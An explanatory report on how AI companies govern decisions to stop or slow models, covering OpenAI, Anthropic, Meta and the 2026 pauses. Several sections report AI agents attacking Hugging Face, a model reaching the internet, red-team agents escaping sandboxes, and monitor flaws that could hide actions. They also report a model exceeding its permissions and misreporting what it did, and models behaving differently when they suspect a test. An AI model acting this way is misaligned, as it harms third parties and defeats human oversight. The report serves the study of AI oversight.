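This is encouraging, but the risk management that the scores measure may not have caused the caution. A careful board will probably appoint a strong risk officer and also avoid dangerous loans, and it might have avoided them without the officer. Ellul and Yerramilli compared each bank with itself over time, which accounts for permanent differences between banks but not for a board that becomes more careful and changes both at once.

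A firm's appetite for risk can also weaken its risk control. At Lehman Brothers, the chief risk officer, Madelyn Antoncic, resisted the firm's growing appetite for risk, and executives moved her to another job in 2007. Lehman collapsed the following year. The firm had both weak risk control and heavy losses, but Antoncic lost power partly because of decisions the executives already wanted to make.

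A stronger test would use a law that forced some banks to give their risk officers more power but exempted similar banks. Even if the banks that had to change became safer, AI companies might not get the same benefit. A bank's risk officer can use decades of figures on bad loans, while nobody has comparable figures for AI systems escaping human control.

### Making carelessness expensive

Courts can give companies a reason to be careful by making them pay for the harm they cause. In the example with two companies, a company gained $10 billion by deploying first instead of waiting. If a company that caused a disaster had to pay a $50 billion penalty, the expected penalty would be 20% of that, or $10 billion. This would cancel the advantage of deploying first. In Tan's own model, the liability has to reach twice what the disaster costs each company.

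A company can't pay more than it has, so the hypothetical investor in staged funding could ignore most of the losses from a $50 billion disaster. After a big enough disaster, there might be no court to collect the money. Tan replies that a company can't know in advance whether a failure would be total, so the fear of paying for a smaller one should make it more careful about both. This argument holds only if the same precautions prevent both kinds of failure, which Tan assumes.

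Liability can hold back an industry, but a government can limit that liability. In the 1950s, American companies were unwilling to build nuclear reactors if one accident could bankrupt them. Congress wanted the reactors, so in 1957 it passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped the total the industry and the government would pay for an accident at $560 million. The companies then went ahead. A government that thought it was in a race for AI could protect its companies in the same way.

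Liability can also lead people to spend money without making anyone safer. In *Defensive Medicine*, Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber (2019) studied American military hospitals, where patients on active duty couldn't sue for negligent treatment but their families could. Their results suggested that doctors spent about 5% less on hospital care for patients who couldn't sue, with no measurable harm to those patients. AI companies worried about lawsuits might likewise run tests that look good in court but miss the real danger.

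Companies could make winning less valuable instead of punishing the careless. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the 2013 model by having every company pledge to give away a share τ of any enormous profits. The pledge multiplies enmity by (1 − τ)/(1 − τd), where d measures how much the companies dislike the causes that get the money, on the same scale as enmity.

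In the race with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the risk was 70%. If d is 0.4, pledging half the profits lowers the risk to 52%, and pledging 80% lowers it to zero. Bova and colleagues found that companies often gain from joining the pledge, especially when the race is dangerous, because they are more likely to survive to enjoy the profits they keep. The pledge would take effect only if every competitor signed. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the winner might be powerful enough to ignore it.

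Fear of losing customers after an accident may also make a company careful, but it wasn't enough at Boeing. In 2011 American Airlines was preparing to order hundreds of fuel-efficient jets from Airbus, and Boeing responded by putting new engines on its old 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. Two of the resulting 737 MAX planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing lost more than $20 billion, and its managers would surely have acted differently if they had expected that. Fear for a company's reputation doesn't help when managers fail to see the danger, and competition with Airbus gave Boeing's managers a reason not to look for it.

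Reputation matters more after a visible accident that people can trace to one company. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another car had hit her. California suspended Cruise's permits and said the company had withheld information about the accident. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. Waymo, Cruise's main competitor, continued to expand.

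## Who inside an AI company can stop a model?

At most AI companies, the chief executive can stop a model, and anyone else who wants to stop one has to persuade the chief executive or the board to do it. OpenAI has published its procedure in enough detail to follow a decision from start to finish.

### One decision at OpenAI

Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that is very good at breaking into computer networks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that speeds up AI research, with two thresholds for each. A model at the "High" threshold would make an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model at the "Critical" threshold would create a new kind of danger, so OpenAI must also have safeguards during development.

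OpenAI staff test the model and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of the company's own leaders. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for deeper tests. If the model has crossed one, staff write a second report, on the safeguards. The group then recommends deploying the model, testing the safeguards further or strengthening them. It tries to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

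The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the decision. That person can reject the group's advice and accept the remaining risk, or decide without hearing from the group. OpenAI says explicitly that the group cannot "filibuster". The company's leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, so a member who gives leaders unwelcome advice depends on those same leaders to be reappointed.

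The Safety and Security Committee, made up of board members, is above the chief executive. It can review the decision and demand reports, and the board can reverse the decision. But under the framework, the company can release a model without the committee's approval. The directors therefore have to intervene to stop a release, unlike in Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchy, where every level must approve.

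The difference matters if the directors don't look at every case. In the earlier example, requiring a second, independent approval cut the share of dangerous projects approved from 40% to 16%. If the committee examined a quarter of the decisions, the share would fall only to 34%.

OpenAI can also lower its own requirements if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would have to confirm this rigorously, announce the change, judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. These limits are sensible, but OpenAI itself would decide whether it had met them, at a time when it would be losing customers.

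### The committee that can delay a release

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sat on the company's Safety and Security Committee until September 2024, when it became an independent committee under Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University (OpenAI, *An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). The following February, OpenAI (2025) stated that the committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved.

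The committee has used this power. Kolter testified in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that it had formally requested two delays and had caused others by asking for more information. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of OpenAI's restructuring, reports this testimony and calls it encouraging. Neither the reasons for the delays nor the models involved are public, so it is unclear from the testimony whether the committee stopped anything dangerous.

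The committee's powers now have some legal backing. OpenAI had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware before it could turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. They obtained 20 concessions, and the restructuring went through in October 2025. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit humanity, not shareholders' profits. The committee, which belongs to the nonprofit that controls the company, can require safeguards, including a halt to a release. The nonprofit can also appoint and remove the company's directors.

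According to Not For Private Gain, the committee is also supposed to have a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety. That would be much stronger than the power in the Preparedness Framework, because the company would need the committee's approval before acting. But OpenAI hasn't published the contract or explained which actions it covers.

The directors' independence is also in doubt. When Not For Private Gain reported in September 2026, every member of the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so most of them would have been overruling a company they helped to run. The agreements required that, by late October, a second director sit only on the nonprofit's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano announced that he was joining the nonprofit's board and the committee. He would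 meet the requirement only if he stayed off the company's board. Christiano puts the risk of catastrophe from losing control of AI at about 15% over three years, so at least one committee member is unlikely to dismiss a warning.

But somebody has to warn him. The committee's members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they had staff of their own. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, some 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had connected suspicious activity with the test and advised that stopping it "was not required". By September, OpenAI had not disclosed whether anyone told the committee. Even if someone had, the power to halt releases would have helped little, because the harm happened during testing.

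The Preparedness Framework already covered some internal deployments, and OpenAI went further in November. A model now needs a safety review to move from research to internal deployment, and another to move from there to release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). This adds a check before internal deployment, which a release committee alone would not provide. However, OpenAI wrote only that its conclusions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee, so it's unclear when either body has to be involved.

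### An outdated rulebook and a disputed team

When OpenAI wrote the 2025 framework, it had not worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need. It expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. If a model did reach it, OpenAI was to halt that model's development until it had specified adequate standards.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it classed a model called Astra as Critical for cyberattacks, its first model at that level. Not For Private Gain complained that the old framework was still in place and that OpenAI was improvising Astra's safeguards, which included isolated test environments and extra monitoring. OpenAI could answer that it had slowed training while it developed the safeguards. Still,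 the case shows a weakness in the original rule. A company that must stop until it has written a standard can start again by writing one, and nobody outside the company has to agree that the standard is good enough.

OpenAI has also reorganised the people who assess these dangers. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denied this, and a spokesperson said that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The newspaper didn't withdraw its report, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Both sides agree that different senior staff are responsible for the different risks, but disagree about whether that arrangement still counts as a team.

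This may be a smaller change than it sounds, because OpenAI had already spread its preparedness work across several teams by April 2025, weeks after its head of Preparedness stepped down, a spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete for *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Specialists may do better work inside the teams they know. But the Safety Advisory Group depends on what staff report, and a danger that involves several subjects could go unreported because no single team is responsible for it. For example, an AI that can break out of its test environment concerns both cybersecurity staff and anyone studying how AI might improve itself.

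### Anthropic's officer, trust and pledge

Under the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force in 2025, the responsible scaling officer and the chief executive jointly decided whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards were adequate. They had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. This gives the officer more formal power than an adviser, but the officer is also a senior colleague of the chief executive. Jared Kaplan, who took the job in 2024, is one of Anthropic's founders and has a large personal stake in the company.

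The Trust is a small group of people with no financial interest in Anthropic who can choose a majority of its directors. It cannot veto a model. To stop one, the trustees would have to persuade or replace the directors, who would then have to overrule the chief executive. That might work against a company that had been reckless for a year, but it would be a slow way to stop a release planned for next week. Anthropic also designed the Trust so that a large enough majority of shareholders can change its powers without the trustees' consent.

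Until February 2026 the policy also included a pledge to stop training more powerful models if Anthropic's models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, and not to resume until the safeguards caught up. Anthropic dropped the pledge when it rewrote the policy. *Semafor* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Kaplan told *Time* that Anthropic wouldn't help anyone by stopping training while others carried on.

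Suppose Anthropic finds that it can't make a new model safe, and a competitor is a month behind. The old policy required the company to stop. Under the new one it can continue, and it judges for itself how big its lead is.

Kaplan's argument is the early objection that review boards slow down only careful teams. Armstrong and colleagues' race model partly supports it, but in that model the risk of disaster is highest when the leading teams are close together, which is when the new policy no longer requires a pause. Anthropic promised instead to publish safety roadmaps and regular reports on the risks of its models. Outsiders will learn more about the danger, but they can no longer hold the company to a promise to pause when the race is close.

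It is hard to say how much that promise was worth. Anthropic made it voluntarily and removed it when competition made it harder to keep, so the company might not have kept it if a model had needed to be stopped. Yet employees and directors who argue for stopping can no longer cite it as a written commitment.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other three companies leave even more to their executives. Under the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, one or more internal councils review plans for handling a dangerous model and decide whether to approve them. That September, the company extended its safety reviews to some large internal deployments, because a model that speeds up AI research can be dangerous even if it is not released.

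Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from February 2025, lets a leadership team approve a release, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. At the highest level of risk, Meta is supposed to stop development. But Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive, chairs the board and controls a majority of shareholders' votes, so nobody inside the company could make him stop. Elon Musk is in a similar position at xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. In its 2025 framework, xAI planned to make particular employees responsible for particular risks, but didn't clearly give them the power to refuse a release.

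The table summarises the formal arrangements. For Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI it follows their 2025 frameworks.

| Company | Who advises | Who decides | Who can overrule | Who appoints them | Are training and internal deployment covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Safety and Security Committee (releases); board | Leadership appoints the advisers; the nonprofit appoints the company's directors | Training at the Critical level; significant internal deployments |
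| Anthropic | Internal and outside experts | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | Board | The Trust can choose most directors | Yes, but the duty to pause training depends on Anthropic's lead |
| Google DeepMind | Safety staff | Internal councils | Google's senior management | Google's senior management | Some large internal deployments; no firm duty to stop training |
| Meta | Research, product and review staff | A leadership team | Mark Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg, directly or through his votes | Training at the highest risk level |
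| xAI | Staff responsible for each risk | Not clearly specified | Elon Musk | Musk | Mostly release |

### How the frameworks scored

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues compared the safety frameworks of twelve companies with normal practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They used 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted groups, covering how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and organises its decisions. They scored each criterion from 0% (the framework doesn't mention it) to 100%, and gave firm commitments higher scores than phrases like "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored the fourth, and two more checked everything for consistency.

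Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. The median across the twelve companies was 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among them would have scored 54%.

The gap was widest in how companies organise decisions, where the median was 20% and a company that copied the best practices would have scored 75%. Other industries already know how to organise such decisions, so the novelty of AI doesn't easily explain the low scores. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Most of the frameworks didn't make clear who had the final decision or a veto. Several companies besides OpenAI measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let the whole industry loosen its standards together.

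These scores measure documents, so a company would do well with an excellent framework that it ignored, and badly with a vague one, however careful its staff were. Stelling and colleagues mention that xAI released its model Grok 4 without the test results it had promised to share. They also scored whether a company had a process, not whether the process was good, so a company could earn marks for a threshold that was far too high.

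The ranking also depends on the method. A separate assessment by AI Lab Watch, which looked at more than the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%. The researchers worked at SaferAI, which had helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third. Anthropic's score is for its policy before the rewrite. Small differences between companies therefore mean little, but only a very large error could turn a median of 18% into a good result.

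### Advice at Google and Axon

In March 2019 Google announced an external council of eight people to advise it on the ethics of AI. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member withdrew. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, before it had met. The employees objected to one member rather than to oversight itself, but the episode showed that Google could close the council without anyone's permission.

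Axon, the American maker of Taser stun guns, had an ethics board that lasted longer and achieved more. In 2019 the board advised against putting facial recognition in police body cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022 it voted eight to four against even a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers. Weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, publicly proposed putting such drones in schools. Nine board members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

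So the board's advice influenced Axon twice, once when the company was willing to listen and once when ignoring the advice became embarrassing. But advisers can resign only once, and the company can then replace them with more agreeable ones. The Axon members could also explain their resignations because Smith had announced his plan, whereas an adviser who resigned over a secret AI model might not be allowed to say why.

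### Outside evaluators, an accord and the law

AI companies have begun to bring in outside evaluators. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators with the same access as employees, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for the first phase.

Apollo is sending six people for four months to investigate whether OpenAI's models might secretly work against the company and whether OpenAI would notice. They can examine unreleased models, training data and records of suspicious behaviour, and they will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unflattering. If they learn something from talking to employees, they can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish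 it independently. They can also say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge, because they can see only some of what employees can. They should still help with the second and third of the five conditions, since they can look for trouble instead of waiting for staff to report it and are less likely than OpenAI's own reviewers to share OpenAI's mistakes. OpenAI still decides whether to stop a model and whether to invite the evaluators back.

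OpenAI presents these assessments as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the signatories agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* describes it as a promise to "self-police". An auditor under the accord could expose a company that broke its own rules, but only embarrassment would then make it change.

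California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act legally requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and a company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Legislators removed a requirement for annual outside audits before passing the law. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. The maximum fine equals what Texas A&M paid after failing to report an infection, and it would be minor for a company that raises tens of billions of dollars.

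A law that punishes companies for breaking promises also gives them a reason to promise less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with the California law and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. It mostly covers models released to the public. It covers internal deployment only in some cases, where the risk is that a model might evade human oversight. It also omits the Preparedness Framework's requirement to halt development of a Critical model. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version. OpenAI (2026) had already said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and went beyond what the law required. Both may be right, in which case OpenAI can break its strictest rules without being fined under the California law.

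European law carries a heavier penalty, up to 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover. For OpenAI, though, the agreements with the two attorneys general may matter more than either, because they give one committee power to halt a release and require directors to put profit aside when they decide. Enforcing the agreements would be difficult, because an attorney general would have to find out what the directors knew and show that they had been thinking about money.

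## What has made AI companies stop or slow down?

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors used their strongest power and dismissed the chief executive. Within five days he was set to return, and most of the directors who had dismissed him had lost their board seats.

### Five days without Sam Altman

OpenAI's six-member board belonged to the nonprofit that controlled the company. On Friday 17 November four of its members, Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, dismissed Sam Altman and removed his ally Greg Brockman as chairman. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no example. Brockman resigned the same day. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, heard the news shortly before the public did.

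Investors spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. Microsoft offered jobs to him, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to accept the offer unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed. Late on 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

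The employees had money at stake. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was about to lead a purchase of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value early that year. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, but it went ahead after he came back. Employees also feared the company would fall apart, many admired Altman, and nobody had given them a convincing reason for firing him. All of these were reasons to sign the letter, so the signatures don't show which mattered most.

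OpenAI's directors weren't trying to stop or pause a model when they dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, so his reinstatement is weaker evidence than it seems that a board can't stop a dangerous AI project. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal followed a breakdown of trust, not concern about safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed him, later said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. If she is right, trust and safety were hard to separate, because directors can't judge how dangerous a model is if they can't rely on what the chief executive tells them.

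OpenAI's directors lost the dispute over Sam Altman's dismissal because the company couldn't operate without its staff, who could work elsewhere. No court overturned the directors' decision. If they had described a specific danger and published their evidence, more of the staff might have supported them. A future board that wanted to stop a profitable model would still face employees and investors with a lot to lose.

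### A test that skipped the safety board

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it the following March. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety board that was supposed to approve such models before deployment. In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to the *New York Times* in June 2024. Microsoft at first denied using GPT-4, then confirmed it.

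OpenAI's directors found out about the test by chance. In *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Altman, the journalist Keach Hagey reports that an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting at which management hadn't mentioned it. Hagey also reports that Toner checked Altman's claim that the joint board had approved three additions to GPT-4 and found that it had approved only one.

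There is no public evidence that the Indian test hurt anyone. Nobody asked the joint board to judge the danger. According to Kokotajlo, once the board learned what had happened, it did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the new Bing more widely.

### Early delays to releases

Companies have held back their models since at least February 2019, when OpenAI published only the smallest version of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared that people would use the larger ones for spam and fake news. It released bigger versions in stages and the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. By then other researchers had built a similar model.

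Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back to do more safety testing and to avoid starting a race. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT that November started one, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. In July 2025 Altman postponed an OpenAI model whose weights the company planned to publish, because it couldn't withdraw them if further tests found a problem. The model came out about three weeks later.

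These companies acted before anyone was hurt, but they delayed only releases. Staff could still use the existing models and train their successors. The two delays that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee formally requested also affected only releases, according to its chairman's testimony in May 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never paused development over safety until that summer.

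### OpenAI's pauses in July and August 2026

The first pause followed the attack on Hugging Face, which disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

OpenAI then paused inference (running a trained model) with its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly and checked the remaining work case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever behaviour scored well.

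OpenAI described these steps on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It said it took them because of the attack and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. Executives told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had already reported on 30 July that Altman said the attack forced OpenAI to pause training. OpenAI didn't decide until 7 August that Astra might be Critical, so that decision can't have caused the first pause.

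OpenAI slowed work on Astra, as its Preparedness Framework required, and voluntarily told the White House that it would delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By 18 August some of Astra's training and testing met the new security standard and continued, but much of it was still on hold. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra, was also on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, though it was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September. It released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after deciding that the model might be Critical.

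It is unclear who made these decisions, because OpenAI wrote only that "we" had slowed down. Altman spoke publicly about the pause, and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, briefed reporters on it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Under the framework, the chief executive or a delegate decides, so management probably ordered the pauses. The Safety and Security Committee may have pushed for them in private, but OpenAI didn't credit it.

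OpenAI has explained who can stop individual jobs. Its monitoring system alerts the safety, security and research teams when it finds that a model has probably crossed an important security boundary. Those teams are expected to pause the job, without having to persuade the chief executive first, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

OpenAI wrote that the pauses caused "great cost and delays", but it gave a figure only for the monitoring. For every 100 units of computing used to run a monitored model, the company uses about 20 more to monitor it. With a fixed supply of chips, it could therefore run about 17% less of that work than it could without monitoring. The figure varies a lot between jobs and doesn't cover computing that OpenAI doesn't monitor.

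OpenAI's research as a whole continued after it paused some training. Fortune (2026) reported, from the company's own data, that the number of experiments per researcher reached its highest recorded level in mid-August. Many of those experiments may have been small, and OpenAI may have resumed some of the paused training by then. Still, a company can hold back its largest training run while its researchers keep running many other experiments.

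### The pause in September

On 20 September a research model that was supposed to be offline found a way to reach the internet during training and contacted a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. If the alert fell under the 30-minute rule, staff took about five times as long as the rule allows.

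OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Nobody reported any damage from the incident, which OpenAI blamed on a configuration error. During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a company statement acknowledging that the agents found unknown software flaws, escaped their restricted environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI added that it had found no route that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors.

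OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of these models on 1 October, after an 11-day pause, but without internet access. It announced this on 23 October, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had published the results of a review they did earlier in the year. They found several flaws in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

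In November OpenAI described a system called Control Room, which can stop a model within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Its monitor, an AI model, can order the stop. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that any job in which a model acts as an agent now needs an approved argument that it is safe before it can run. This reverses the burden of proof at Thiokol, where engineers had to prove that a launch was unsafe. If Control Room fails, frontier research models stop working until it recovers. The 35 seconds start only once a person or the monitor decides to intervene, so the system wouldn't by itself have prevented a long discussion on 20 September.

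### Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but the *Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September that the company had shelved it. In internal tests, the model sometimes went beyond what it had permission to do and didn't always tell users accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

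Jain described a trade-off behind the failure. Engineers want a model to keep working when a task gets hard, but a more persistent model is more likely to push past a restriction. In July, OpenAI had described the same problem in another model, which it was testing internally. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they met a barrier, but this one often kept looking for ways around it.

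OpenAI decided to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra the day before its annual developer conference, though nobody outside the company had forced it to and the model wasn't the one involved in the September incident. Some users threatened to switch to Anthropic. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that no private company should be making it. A competitor might use the delay to release a worse model.

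The cancellation affected only the release. OpenAI planned to keep using the same base model to build later versions of GPT-6, so its staff would still train and test it. Cancelling a release protects customers, and anyone they might attack with the model, but it doesn't protect outsiders from a model that escapes during a test. The model had fewer restrictions inside the company than it would have had in public. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards it was already using for customers in July would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

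The tests that inform release decisions may not be reliable either. Before releasing the original Astra, OpenAI tested whether it would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to in 56% of tests and Astra never did, so OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model yet. On the day OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 became public, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in the institute's own simulations. The two groups used different tests, and Astra often seemed to suspect that it was in a simulation. But reviewers who had seen only OpenAI's results would have been too confident about the model.

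### Anthropic's halted tests and delayed training

Anthropic found a similar problem in its own records. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude had broken into three organisations during cybersecurity tests, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Staff discovered the breaches, the earliest from April, by reviewing 141,000 test runs.

In August Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Twelve days after that article appeared, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity tests and paused some higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. Anthropic may have seen no contradiction, because it blamed three breaches on badly configured tests.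 Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such pauses were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing".

On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced a longer delay. Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the expensive first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted to better protect the model's weights from theft and do more work on alignment.

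Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up half of it, though smaller experiments continued and would recover some of the lost time. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were following. Pretraining was still on hold in early December, and Amodei said he would extend the delay if security wasn't good enough by January.

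Anthropic also restricted internal deployment. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research meant to make later models more capable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes this as an experiment and a first step towards limiting AI that improves itself. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides whether the exemption covers research that serves both safety and capability.

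The techtrenches.dev blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that no outsider saw the original November date or can check when pretraining begins. Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October. A company can be sued for a false statement in a prospectus, so even this critic believes that Anthropic postponed something. Anthropic kept releasing products, including new versions of two models on 9 November. Earlier in the year, it had held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei thought this delay had probably lost the company much of a lead of several months.

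### Meta's delay

In September Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He said this while suggesting that the industry didn't need to slow down together. Meta had disclosed in August that a Muse model had broken into another company during a test that an outside contractor had set up badly. It isn't clear whether the breach and the delay were connected, or how long the delay was. Zuckerberg controls Meta, so he could have released the model anyway.

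### The cases compared

| Case | Who decided | What prompted it | Did harm come first? | What stopped | For how long | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI | Fear of misuse | No | Release of larger versions | About nine months | Little |
| Claude, 2022 | Anthropic | Safety testing; fear of a race | No | Release | Several months | ChatGPT came out first |
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | Microsoft went ahead | No approval from the joint safety board | None known | Nothing | – | – |
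| Altman's dismissal, 2023 | Four directors | Loss of trust | No | No model | Five days | Three of the four lost their seats |
| OpenAI's model with public weights, 2025 | Altman | Need for more tests | No | Release | About three weeks | Little |
| Delays reported in May 2026 | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Not public | Not public | Releases | Not public | Not public |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Probably management | Attack on Hugging Face | Yes | Some training and internal use | Two weeks for training | Lost research time; more monitoring |
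| Astra, August 2026 | Probably management | Test results | Not from Astra | Some training and internal use; release | Largest run until 28 August; release until 3 September | Lost research time |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Probably management | A model reached the internet | A breach, but no reported damage | Training, testing and tool use for top models | 11 days | OpenAI reported a competitive cost |
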